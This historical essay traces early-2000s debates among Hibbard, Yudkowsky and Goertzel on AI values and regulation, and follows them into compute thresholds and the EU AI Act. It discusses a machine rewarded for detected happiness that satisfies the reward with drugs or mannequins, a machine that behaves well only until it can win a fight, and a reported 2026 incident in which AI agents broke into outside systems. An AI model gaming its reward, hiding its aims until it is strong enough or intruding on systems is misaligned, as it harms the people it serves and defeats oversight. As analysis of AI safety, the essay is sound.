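On 26 May, Hibbard (2003) argued for happiness in particular on the basis of grounding, which means tying a word or value to sensory experience. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses, he wrote, unless it connects the word "horse" with the sight, sound, smell and touch of horses. He thought the same was true of "altruism." Some of his critics thought that human happiness was too narrow and that an AI should be altruistic toward everyone and everything. Hibbard replied that a machine would need a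 great deal of reinforcement learning before such a phrase meant anything to it, and that it would need values to drive that learning. A value stated in words would come too late for this, but he thought happiness could be used from the start because programs could already recognize emotions in faces and voices, or soon would.

This is a good argument that a machine built on reinforcement learning must start with something it can detect. It is less convincing for a machine that learns about the world by making predictions, as Yudkowsky's does in the thunderstorm. A machine can also detect plenty of things other than happiness. Hibbard feared that corporations would build machines to maximize profit, and a program can read a bank balance far more reliably than a facial expression.

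Hibbard also argued that happiness would keep humans "in the loop." If people's values changed, different things would make them happy, and the machine would adjust. He hoped it would even speed up moral progress, for example by discovering that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones and then promoting tolerance. A machine that depended on people in this way would have no motive to design a successor that didn't. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine's morality to grow. He thought the future would probably regard the people of 2003 as barbarians, and that no civilization should be allowed to fix its morality for the next billion years. But he wanted the machine to understand moral improvement, whereas Hibbard expected it to adjust to whatever made people happy.

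Schoon found happiness an odd thing to aim at, because he regarded it as a signal that a person has achieved a goal. Hibbard agreed that happiness was a signal in humans, but said the machine's goal would be to observe it.

### Bliss-bots and mannequins

A machine whose goal is to observe happiness might find easier ways to produce it than improving people's lives. Schoon warned that a machine that followed its instructions literally, without understanding their purpose, might send "nano-serotonin-reuptake-inhibiting-bliss-bots" into everyone, microscopic robots that would act on the brain like antidepressants. Hibbard replied that drugs bring only short-term happiness, and that an intelligent machine would learn this and avoid them. That may be true of existing drugs, but a superintelligent machine might invent one that never wears off.

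Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation. On 29 May, Hibbard (2003) answered by defining happiness as whatever his happiness recognizer detected, and specified that experts in human behavior would train the recognizer. Yudkowsky (2003) replied less than two hours later that this definition could be satisfied by "euphoride," his name for a pleasure drug, or by quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins." He added that the machine would appear to work properly as long as it lacked the power to replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried, so years of good behavior would prove very little.

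The next morning, Hibbard (2003) answered that Yudkowsky was describing a reflex, in which a machine grabs whatever satisfies it immediately. He argued that an intelligent machine would plan for the long term, and would learn to equate human happiness with a loving family, enough food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and addiction.

Hibbard again compared this process to a baby's love for its mother. The baby begins with simple values such as warmth, milk, smiles and the sound of a voice. As its mind develops, it connects these with a detailed understanding of its mother as a person, and comes to love her. Hibbard called this "elaboration" and expected it in any truly intelligent machine. He gave himself as an example. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with "a doll and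 a tape recording."

Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky's argument would count against any grounded definition of values. He thought the institute had left its own supergoal ungrounded to avoid such imaginary dangers, and so had created a loophole for people with bad intentions. The first objection has some merit, because a machine that judges its performance through its senses can always, in principle, be fooled or fool itself. But if the problem affects every grounded value, it affects happiness too.

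Hibbard did not explain why a machine that understands what makes people happy would care about the people themselves, rather than the faces and voices that trigger its reward. He had told Schoon that elaboration was the same as creating subgoals. But a machine that values friendship and family life only as subgoals has no reason to keep them once mannequins bring it more reward.

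## Regulation or trust in the programmers: the 2003 dispute and its sequel

Hibbard wanted governments to require everyone to build the kind of machine that Yudkowsky thought would fill the world with mannequins. He began his May 2003 critique by saying that the institute had overlooked politics, and he and Yudkowsky argued about this for the rest of the month.

### Who will own the largest machines

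Hibbard expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs in AI, and thought many of them would want their machines to serve everyone. He did not think this would help much, because wealthy organizations would get the ideas by reading the published research, hiring the researchers or buying their work. A government could also seize the work and forbid its publication, as he said the US government had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on computers costing $5 billion, whose owners would decide what the machines valued. A corporation would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power.

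Hibbard thought only a strong public movement could force such owners to protect everyone else. The movement would need to win laws like those that already restrained makers of cars and household chemicals, and an agency to enforce them. On 26 May, he wrote that even well-meaning institutions "may fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives" (Hibbard, 2003).

Yudkowsky had rejected regulation two years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*. He predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable," because a committee would enforce whatever seemed most plausible to it. Every compulsory design feature he had heard proposed was supposed to be "unbreakable" or "nonremovable." A legislator who thought this way would want the machine's goals fixed permanently and would see the ability to revise them as a loophole. Yudkowsky considered that ability essential to safety,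 so he feared the law would ban it.

He also did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a friendly machine and let a court verify compliance. He compared a friendliness law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into parts that can be changed separately. Programmers who understand the idea try to do this anyway, and the law could force the others only to write code that looks modular.

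Yudkowsky relied instead on a kind of natural selection among projects. He argued that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were also the most likely to solve the problem of friendliness. A review board would help only if some leading project was less competent than the board, and it would impose its ideas on all the better projects as well. But elsewhere in the same document he wrote that faster computers reduce the intelligence needed to build an AI without reducing the intelligence needed to work out how to make it friendly. With vast computing power, any good hacker might be able to build one. The safeguard he relied on would therefore weaken as computers improved, which is partly why he wanted a friendly AI built soon.

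### Accident or ill will

On 10 May, in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied that few people want to destroy the world on purpose: "The problem is people doing it by accident." He argued that a company that told its machine to maximize profit would not take over the world, because the machine would not do what the company thought it had said. In his view, people who fought over an AI's values were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide."

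Yudkowsky argued that the hard part was getting any values to work in a machine. If a builder knew how to do that, he thought, it would not be hard to find fair values that represented all of humanity. He could hardly believe that someone with the necessary understanding would use it for anything as "small and mean" as profit or military power.

But being able to build a fair machine is different from wanting to. Yudkowsky assumed that a deep enough understanding of morality would more or less make a machine's builders good, though he never assumed that intelligence would make the machine itself good. Hibbard had pointed out that a person with this understanding may also work for somebody else. Yudkowsky answered that the institute was a nonprofit and that he was not for sale at any price, but this addressed the concern only in his own case.

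The danger of accidents also does not count against regulation in general. Laws on cars and household chemicals, Hibbard's own examples, exist largely because well-meaning people have accidents. Yudkowsky's case against regulation also depended on the claim that regulators would not know how to prevent an AI accident. He listed six assumptions on which he thought Hibbard's politics rested, and rejected all of them. Hibbard (2003) answered each one the next day.

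| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term." Intelligence means understanding the long-term effects of one's behavior. |
| An AI's power depends on its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory and kind of AI. | Power depends on hardware and on algorithms, and nobody can keep essential algorithms secret from powerful organizations. |
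| No AI improves itself rapidly, so there is no "first" AI. AIs enter society a bit at a time. | He asked where this came from. His book discusses how AIs should be trained and how they will evolve. |
| Anyone can make an AI that does anything, and AI morality is an easy problem. | He never said that building a safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | People already expect government workers to do this for nuclear power. Without such regulation, AIs will be unsafe. |
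| Officials can understand which design choices matter to the public, and controlling those choices is worth more than the builders' greater competence. | AIs built for profit may empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and AIs built for military victory may kill many people. |

Hibbard's comparison with nuclear power is weaker than he made it sound. Inspectors can judge a reactor because engineers know a great deal about what makes one fail, and nobody in 2003 knew nearly as much about machine minds. On 26 May, Hibbard added that designers would have to satisfy the regulators, many of whom would be very smart, as the government employees on the Manhattan Project had been. If some brilliant designers refused to cooperate, he argued, others just as brilliant would agree to. The people who understand a design best would then have to explain it, but inspectors would still need to judge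 whether their explanation was sound or merely persuasive.

Goertzel had meanwhile written, in a message of 23 May that Hibbard quoted, that the most important division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and people who expected a soft one. He thought Hibbard was exploring safeguards that a soft takeoff would allow, such as regulation and careful peer review, whereas much of what the institute said applied to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

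Both men partly confirmed this. Hibbard agreed that regulation would be too late if the singularity came too quickly for governments to act. But he expected years or even decades to pass between the first intelligent machines and the singularity, because a machine would need long experience to develop good judgment. Yudkowsky wrote that if AIs could not rapidly improve themselves, and officials could understand the choices involved, he might "write it off as ordinary politics."

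Takeoff speed does not explain the whole disagreement, though. A slow takeoff gives a legislature time to act, but the legislature still has to work out which values to require. Builders can also give a machine the wrong values by accident, however fast the takeoff is.

### One enforceable rule

On 26 May, Yudkowsky asked for one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if the government tried to enforce it. He said every previous supporter of AI regulation had failed this challenge. Hibbard (2003) answered three days later with a draft, warning that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and that professionals would need to refine it.

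Hibbard's one-sentence rule covers any machine that learns and runs at N or more operations a second. The machine's makers must start it off with human happiness as its sole reward, detected by the recognizer from his 2001 proposal. He counted a machine as learning if its responses to inputs change over time. He guessed that N should be 10^15, about a million times the speed of a single chip in 2001.

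Hibbard wanted N low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a human, and high enough to exclude ordinary computing. Most weather models would be exempt at any speed because they do not learn. Owners of other harmless programs could apply for an exemption and submit to inspection. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

Hibbard then described two ways to enforce the rule until the singularity, after which safe AIs would take over enforcement. In the strict version, only a government project could develop learning machines above the limit. Private companies could work on the project, and several teams could pursue competing designs, as the Manhattan Project had done with its bombs. The National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee the reviews. He could imagine a budget on the scale of US defense spending, then about $400 billion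 a year, and hoped that such resources would draw talented designers away from illegal projects. In the looser version, the government would also license private projects and embed inspectors in their design teams. The designers would have to convince the inspectors that they were following the rule.

Hibbard would start the search for illegal projects with computer chips. Chips are widely sold but made in only a few factories, so the government could require manufacturers to build in a control. He borrowed the idea from an industry plan to put copyright protection in every chip, although he opposed that plan. Any chip faster than a set limit, either a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N, would detect when it was working with many others on the same problem, and would stop unless its owner had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, the government could ban open sales of such chips and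 reserve them for inspected computing centers.

The police would also use informers, because an AI project needs many people, and members of outlaw groups "get into feuds and turn each other in." Hibbard expected the first intelligent machine to appear in a facility like the one that housed Japan's Earth Simulator. That supercomputer performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, a twenty-fifth of N. Treaties would prohibit military use of learning machines above the limit and provide for inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

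He also listed some ways the plan could go wrong. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million make devices vastly faster than N. Goertzel's Novamente might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second. Saddam Hussein might buy a million PlayStation 2 consoles and hire brilliant designers to build an unsafe AI in a remote province of Kazakhstan. Hibbard did not claim to have an answer to each case, and said any strategy would have to adapt.

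### Values and chips

Yudkowsky replied with the mannequin example. Hibbard (2003), answering the next day, quoted him as adding that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal." Hibbard countered that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety by eliminating intelligence.

The mannequin problem is worse for a law than for a single builder, because the law would make every project repeat the same mistake. But it applies only to the sentence about happiness. A government could replace that sentence with another requirement and keep the licenses, inspectors, chip controls and treaties. It could even use them to enforce a complete ban. Yudkowsky's argument about modular code also applies mainly to rules about design. An inspector can count the chips in a building without knowing whether a machine cares about people.

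Hibbard's enforcement plan has other weaknesses. A more efficient algorithm would let an illegal project use fewer chips. Hibbard called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem," and hoped that the democracies, being richer, would create a safe singularity first. The strict version also gives the most powerful machine to a government, and he expected government owners to value military power. He relied on voters to prevent this.

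Some people on the list had little faith in voters. Samantha Atkins (2003) wrote on 21 May that the vast majority of Americans believe in demons, can't find Iraq on a map and barely understand simple algebra. On 29 May, Yudkowsky (2003) wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows." He said democracy's known faults would lead to "predictable kills" in a singularity, and that Hibbard's draft had just demonstrated one.

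Hibbard thanked him for being honest, and said people would have to decide whether they trusted their elected representatives or the institute. In a note below his critique, Hibbard wrote that the institute's contempt for the public reminded him of Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. He warned that movements that claim to serve humanity while despising ordinary people always cause misery when they gain power.

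Yudkowsky and Atkins were talking about competence, while Hibbard was mostly concerned with interests. People who can't do algebra should not design a superintelligence, but they may still be right not to let its owners decide everything. The draft was an odd example of democracy's faults, since no legislature had seen it. One scientist wrote it in three days, and he would have made the same mistake if he had been one of the programmers Yudkowsky preferred to trust.

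### From a private project to an international halt

Hibbard kept asking how the institute expected to succeed without politics. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he doubted that the institute could develop true AI before Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project and threaten the staff with prison. He said this had happened to George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

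The following May, Hibbard (2006) asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* whether the institute planned to build AI first and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government? The question was hard for Yudkowsky because a safe design does not protect anyone from careless people who don't adopt it. In 2001 his policy had been to build a friendly AI early and persuade other projects to use the theory. In an essay published in 2008, he still thought it vastly easier to raise a hundred million dollars than to push through a global political change.

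By 2023 Yudkowsky was demanding such a change. In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would track all advanced chips sold, cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

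Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), argued for an enforced halt at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Later that year, MIRI researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of those above 10^22.

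Much of this resembles the enforcement half of Hibbard's draft, which included limits on computing power, control of chips, treaties and inspectors. But Yudkowsky still did not accept Hibbard's view of values, and he wanted nobody to build the machine. A halt avoids his old objection to regulation because inspectors do not have to decide whether a machine is friendly.

It does conflict with his 2001 argument that no ban could stop a lone programmer in a basement. In the 2020s, leading companies trained their models in huge data centers full of specialized chips, much as Hibbard had expected. This makes a ban easier to police, but only until better algorithms or cheaper chips let smaller groups do the same work. Yudkowsky's falling cap is meant to address this.

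### Computing limits in law

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021 and began enforcing its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. A five-year process would be far too slow for a hard takeoff. A hard takeoff could still happen, but so far events have been closer to Hibbard's expectation that governments would have time to act once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence.

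The EU also uses a numerical threshold to decide which models need the most attention. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities," and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold measures total computation, whereas Hibbard's N measures speed. A machine running at 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold.

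Companies reach 10^25 operations much sooner by running thousands of chips together. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. Ten thousand of them could reach 10^25 in about twelve days if they never sat idle. A single H100 is roughly as fast as the machines that Hibbard wanted to confine to government or licensed projects. He proposed a limit of 10^12 operations per second for ordinary chips, which he thought should be plenty for home use, but Sony's PlayStation 5, released in 2020, performs about ten times that many.

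The EU law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better hardware and algorithms, and allows it to classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. This partly addresses Hibbard's worry about a very efficient Novamente, provided regulators find out about the system.

Crossing the EU's threshold has milder consequences than crossing Hibbard's. He would have outlawed any learning machine above N that did not start by valuing human happiness. In the EU, companies may build the largest models and choose what those models value, but they must address risks of large-scale harm. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), these risks include loss of control and harmful manipulation, the latter being the danger that most worried Hibbard.

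Enforcement looks more like what Hibbard had in mind. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and corrective measures, and can fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access to it, including its source code. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the office's anonymous reporting channel for insiders, which Hibbard's informers could have used.

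The office used its powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security and independent evaluation of models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

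Yudkowsky's doubt about whether officials can understand the answers remains relevant. The evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They can call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Hibbard's remedy of putting the burden on the designers may help. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

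The incidents of July 2026 support parts of both men's arguments. Joana Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached real organizations because a misconfiguration left supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. These were accidents, as Yudkowsky had feared, and they happened at wealthy companies competing to build the most powerful models, where Hibbard had expected even well-meaning people to compromise on safety.

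In the United States, California and New York have passed narrower laws, neither of which specifies what values developers must give their models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

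So far, embedded inspection has depended on promises by the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded outside evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Hibbard's inspectors would have had more authority, because a company that could not convince them would have been breaking the law.

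### Who writes the values now

Hibbard predicted that companies would build machines to value profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published detailed guidance on how their models should behave, OpenAI in its *Model Spec*, first released in 2024, and Anthropic in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. But both companies say that their models should not treat the company's commercial success as a goal in itself. Anthropic also instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

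Hibbard was right, however, that companies would make the choice. They write these documents and can revise them, and they earn money from models that customers want to use. Profit can influence how a company trains a model even if the company does not list profit among the model's values.

Both companies have experimented with asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the results. About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. In 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its *Model Spec* and adopted some of the resulting suggestions.

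Hibbard had ended his draft regulation with a section on the consent of the governed, by which he meant control through elected governments. The people in these trials could give their opinions, but the companies decided what to do with those opinions.

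## Goertzel's 2004 proposal: growth, choice and joy

Hibbard wanted elected governments to choose the values of superintelligent machines, and Yudkowsky trusted the people who would build them. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) was not sure that American-style democracy was the best approach, but he also did not want one person or a tiny research team to make the choice. He hoped that a broad group of people would decide together, and left the question of how for another essay. He himself favored machines that increase happiness, growth and choice throughout the universe, a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth.

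Goertzel took the word "transcension" from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for the passage from human civilization to one shaped by superhuman minds. A singularity is a transcension that happens quickly, but the word also covers one that takes ten thousand years. He admitted that people's decisions might not affect the outcome, because every route might end in the same state or humanity might join a world that other minds already occupy. He had no idea how likely this was. In either case, people could only decide whether to transcend at all, so he concentrated on the possibility that different decisions now lead to different futures.

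### Putting the abstract values on top

Goertzel had long doubted that a machine's kindness to humans would last. In January 2001, someone suggested to him that the first AIs able to reproduce without human help should be friendly enough to want friendly offspring. He replied on his weblog, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, that they probably would be, but he doubted this would still be true of "the 99'th generation after that."

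Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to explain how Novamente's goals would work. Goertzel found that part of the system hard to describe by itself, but in March 2002 he sent the SL4 list a rough section on Friendly AI from a book he was writing (Goertzel 2002, *Novamente goal system*). Two months later, *Thoughts on AI Morality* gave a fuller account, which distinguished basic values from the rules people derive from them. Nearly all cultures value human life, for example, but disagree about whether the state may execute murderers. If humans draw such different rules from similar values, he argued, nobody should expect a machine with a completely different mind to arrive at modern Western morality on its own. Its makers would have to supply some values, and those values would have to survive when the machine rewrote itself.

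Goertzel thought that abstract values had the best chance of lasting. He believed every mind organizes its concepts in what he called a dual network, a hierarchy in which abstract concepts control more specific ones, with other links running in all directions. In this hierarchy, "value life" belongs above "value human life," which belongs above "do not kill." Yudkowsky had put friendliness to humans, a fairly specific value, at the top and more general values beneath it. Goertzel expected a mind arranged this way to reorganize itself as it grew and lose its friendliness in the process.

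Yudkowsky expected a friendly machine to protect its friendliness as it rewrote itself. Goertzel thought the rewriting might erase that goal, since it was one more part of a changing system. Neither man could calculate the odds, but Goertzel thought the chance of failure was extremely high and believed that Yudkowsky thought it fairly low. In a message that Yudkowsky quoted on the SL4 list that May, Goertzel compared their arguments to the rough reasoning about weather stability that was popular before Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. He said their intuitions would very probably prove wrong, a warning that applies equally to his own intuition that abstract values last longer.

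Goertzel also sorted his values by how easily an engineer could build them in. A program can measure whether it has created new patterns, how varied its patterns are and whether it has preserved the useful old ones. He wired Novamente's PleasureNode, a component roughly equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in the brain, to respond to these three qualities. Life and happiness are harder to build in, because a young machine has no concept of either. Once it forms one, the concept will be spread across so much of its mind that an engineer might damage the concept by trying to connect it to the PleasureNode. Goertzel proposed that teachers directly raise the machine's pleasure when it was with living things and happy people, so that it would learn to value them.

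This resembles Hibbard's plan to reward machines for human happiness, but in Goertzel's design the reward for new patterns comes first and is more deeply built in. He warned that a machine without a good way to recognize people's feelings might become superintelligent at mathematics or analyzing weather data without ever learning to tell whether a human is happy. He gave the values that are harder to measure "at least a prayer of survival," but his design makes the easiest ones to measure the most secure, which suits engineers better than everyone else.

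Early experiments also forced Goertzel to add a value he had hoped to leave out. His prototypes needed to value their own health, because a simple machine can use up all its memory long before it can reason that this would be bad for others. He thought engineers might be able to remove this value once the machine had matured.

### How the three values fit together

By 2004, Goertzel had settled on three values, which he introduced one at a time, starting with happiness alone. A machine that maximized only total happiness might turn the universe into one endless wave of pleasure, an ideal he associated with an SL4 member who posted as Metaqualia. Thought, life and everything else people know might then disappear.

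He therefore added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. A library of ten thousand different books contains more pattern than ten thousand copies of one book. Unchanging bliss adds no new patterns, so growth rules it out. But a machine built to maximize only happiness and growth has little reason to keep people, who are often unhappy and could be replaced by something more interesting. Goertzel wrote that humans are "basically begging to be transcended." Such a machine could painlessly destroy unhappy or unproductive minds and put better ones in their place, much as a machine built to maximize average happiness does better when unhappy people die.

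Goertzel relied on choice to protect against this. He wanted sentient beings to decide their own destiny, even if they chose unhappiness or stagnation. Under this principle, a person's wish to go on living counts for something even when a happier mind could replace them.

In 2002 Goertzel had called compassion the key to getting machines to treat humans well. Two years later he considered making it a fourth value, but concluded that it follows from the other three. He reasoned that minds that respect each other's choices and want to spread joy and growth will usually find that being good to others gets the others to help. He thought compassion had evolved this way in small tribes, whose members needed one another to survive. He conceded that this argument supports only a moderate level of compassion, and that it was harder to see how compassion would evolve in a society as large as modern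 America. It is harder still to see why a superintelligence would feel compassion for people whose help it does not need, so how well it treated them would depend mostly on its respect for choice.

Rafal Smigrodzki, another SL4 member, proposed a principle with even less content: "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel argued that it was nearly equivalent to his own. He reasoned that only minds that can choose can accept a rule, and that they also need to grow in knowledge and self-awareness because they sometimes accept bad rules out of ignorance. Smigrodzki then offered a more abstract version, which required only goals and rules that would achieve them. Goertzel answered that a psychopath's plans could meet this standard. The exchange shows a limit to his preference for abstraction, since removing details from a value may help it last but may also remove the ones that protected people.

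### The man who would not stop playing

Suppose a man decides to spend the rest of his life alone in a simulated world, playing a game he has already mastered. He is fairly content but learns nothing. Goertzel wanted people to be free to choose stagnation, which suggests the machine should leave him alone. But Goertzel also wrote that free choice is not an absolute commandment. It is one of three quantities, along with growth and joy, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

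Goertzel gave no weights for happiness, growth and choice, so two people could accept his principle and still disagree about what the machine should do with the man. Suppose the man scores 6 out of 10 for happiness, 0 for growth and 10 for choice if the machine leaves him alone. If it drags him out and makes him learn the violin, and he comes to enjoy it, he scores 8, 8 and 0. With equal weights, each option totals 16. Doubling the weight on choice favours leaving him alone, by 26 to 16, while doubling the weight on growth favours the violin, by 24 to 16.

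Persuasion might be better than either option, because a man talked into trying the violin gains some growth and keeps his freedom. But a superintelligence could probably talk him into anything, and Goertzel gave no test for telling a free choice from one arranged by a cleverer mind. On free will, he referred readers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves*. He also left happiness undefined, since working out what it is could be part of the goal. At one point he suggested that a mind is happy when it determines enough of its own destiny by free choice. By that definition, a man forced to take up the violin could hardly score 8, and happiness would no longer be clearly separate from choice.

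One person retiring into a private game would hardly matter, because Goertzel measured growth across the whole universe, but everyone doing so would. He considered a version of his principle in which choice comes first and the machine considers happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. People in separate games have no conflicts, so they could stagnate forever under this version, and he counted that against it. This implies that the machine should do something about stagnation once enough people choose it, but he did not say how many would be enough or what the machine should do.

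When two beings' choices conflict, Goertzel's rule was to side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe. Suppose a superintelligence wants to use the computer that runs the man's game to discover new mathematics. Its plan creates far more pattern than his, so he loses the computer unless his misery outweighs the gain. People would most need protection from more capable minds, but the principle of choice protects them least against such minds, because the more capable mind will usually win under this rule.

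### Human and humane

Yudkowsky read a draft of the essay and told Goertzel that its summary of Friendly AI did not do justice to his theory. They talked further, but Goertzel was still not certain he understood it, so he criticized a theory of his own that he thought was similar, which he called Humane AI. He based it on Yudkowsky's remark that "humane" is what we, as humans, wish we were. A Humane AI would adopt compassion, for example, but not tribalism, which is just as human but would hopefully be rejected by most people after careful thought and discussion.

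Goertzel doubted that this described a single set of values, because different ways of adding up people's wishes might produce different results. He also doubted that the results would be good. Most people consider belief in God a valuable part of human nature, but he thought that nearly every ethical system that included it was seriously flawed, and he felt a duty to keep that belief out of machines. Designers who asked what people would wish for if they were wiser would need a standard of wisdom that people's present wishes do not provide.

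Goertzel expected a machine that started with Voluntary Joyous Growth to do more to help people become wiser. If people then chose a humane machine, and it made them happier and helped them grow, his machine would support that choice anyway.

Goertzel acknowledged that it might seem "bizarrely egomaniacal" to judge most of humanity wrong, but pointed out that most people had once considered slavery ethical. The slavery example is good evidence that majorities make moral mistakes, but it does not make one researcher more likely to be right, and Goertzel himself had said that no one person should choose. He also admitted that his values fit modern America, with its emphasis on individual choice, progress and pleasure, better than they fit many other cultures.

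### Whether humanity has to survive

Human survival has no special weight in Voluntary Joyous Growth. A machine that follows the principle values people because they can be happy, grow and choose, and it would value any other being for the same reasons. Goertzel wrote that leaving the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth was much more important than whether the human race as such continued for millions of years. He saw beauty in a species that realizes it has made itself obsolete and chooses to die well. He added that he was being intentionally outrageous and would never act against his own species.

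Philip Sutton, who reviewed a draft, noticed that Goertzel had left out preserving what already exists. Goertzel named this value Nostalgia and replied that it was not very important to him as a principle, although he was attached to his family, his pets and his Jimi Hendrix CDs. He thought the universe was big enough to keep the most important old things and still have room for new ones, but he would choose growth if it ever filled up.

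Goertzel's practical advice was kinder to humanity. He reasoned that a transcension would be easier to achieve if fewer people opposed it, so its builders should try as hard as possible to let anyone who wished go on living on Earth as before. But he did not believe anyone could guarantee this. The builders could lie about the lack of a guarantee, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against most people's will. Goertzel chose persuasion because it respected people's freedom to choose. He was optimistic that it would work, since people had eventually embraced nearly every technology, but he did not say what the builders should do if it failed.

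He also argued that his values were in harmony with the universe. Jef Allbright had pointed out on the SL4 list that the universe grows, and Goertzel added that evolution had produced creatures with stronger wills and, in his view, a deeper capacity for joy. Friendliness to humans seemed to him to resist the natural process by which the old gives way to the new. But evolution has also produced parasites and mass extinctions, which few people would take as a guide. As Hibbard had told Schoon the year before, values can only come from other values. Goertzel accepted that ethics has to start from a choice that reason alone cannot make.

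Goertzel's argument is useful as a prediction about which values will last. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Goertzel suspected that growth, joy and choice were attractors for many complex systems, and that a machine rewriting itself would therefore tend to keep them. He classed "Don't kill humans" with "Don't eat yellow snow" as a rule too specific to last.

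If Goertzel was right, however, bad values can last too. He described the lust for power as simple and abstract enough to survive repeated rewriting, but this did not worry him much because he thought somebody would probably have to program it in on purpose. Yet a machine designed to fill the universe with new patterns would need matter and energy, including some that people use, so it could seek power without valuing it for its own sake.

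### Building the values in

To give a machine its values, Goertzel planned for its makers to teach it by example, scold it when it behaved badly, and spend much of their time studying and modifying its brain. He thought it would need at least one specific ethical system as well as abstract principles, though he doubted that the specific rules would survive a transcension.

He also wanted the machine's design to express the values so thoroughly that any others would feel unnatural to it. Novamente consists of many small, semi-independent programs, or agents, that work on a shared store of knowledge, and Goertzel considered their independence a form of choice. The process that creates new concepts could earn a reward for concepts that contain a lot of new pattern (growth) and for concepts that the system enjoys thinking about (joy), while the process that draws logical conclusions could earn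 one for surprising conclusions. He thought it almost absurd to try building "Be nice to humans" into a machine's workings in this way.

But these measures concern the machine's own joy, growth and choice. A machine could give its own parts great independence and delight in its new ideas without caring whether people have either. To direct the machine's attention outward, Goertzel proposed a Universal Mind Simulator, with sub-units that study and simulate other minds throughout the universe. He hoped this would incline the machine to respect those minds, but accurate models of them would be just as useful for deceiving them.

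### AI Buddha and AI Big Brother

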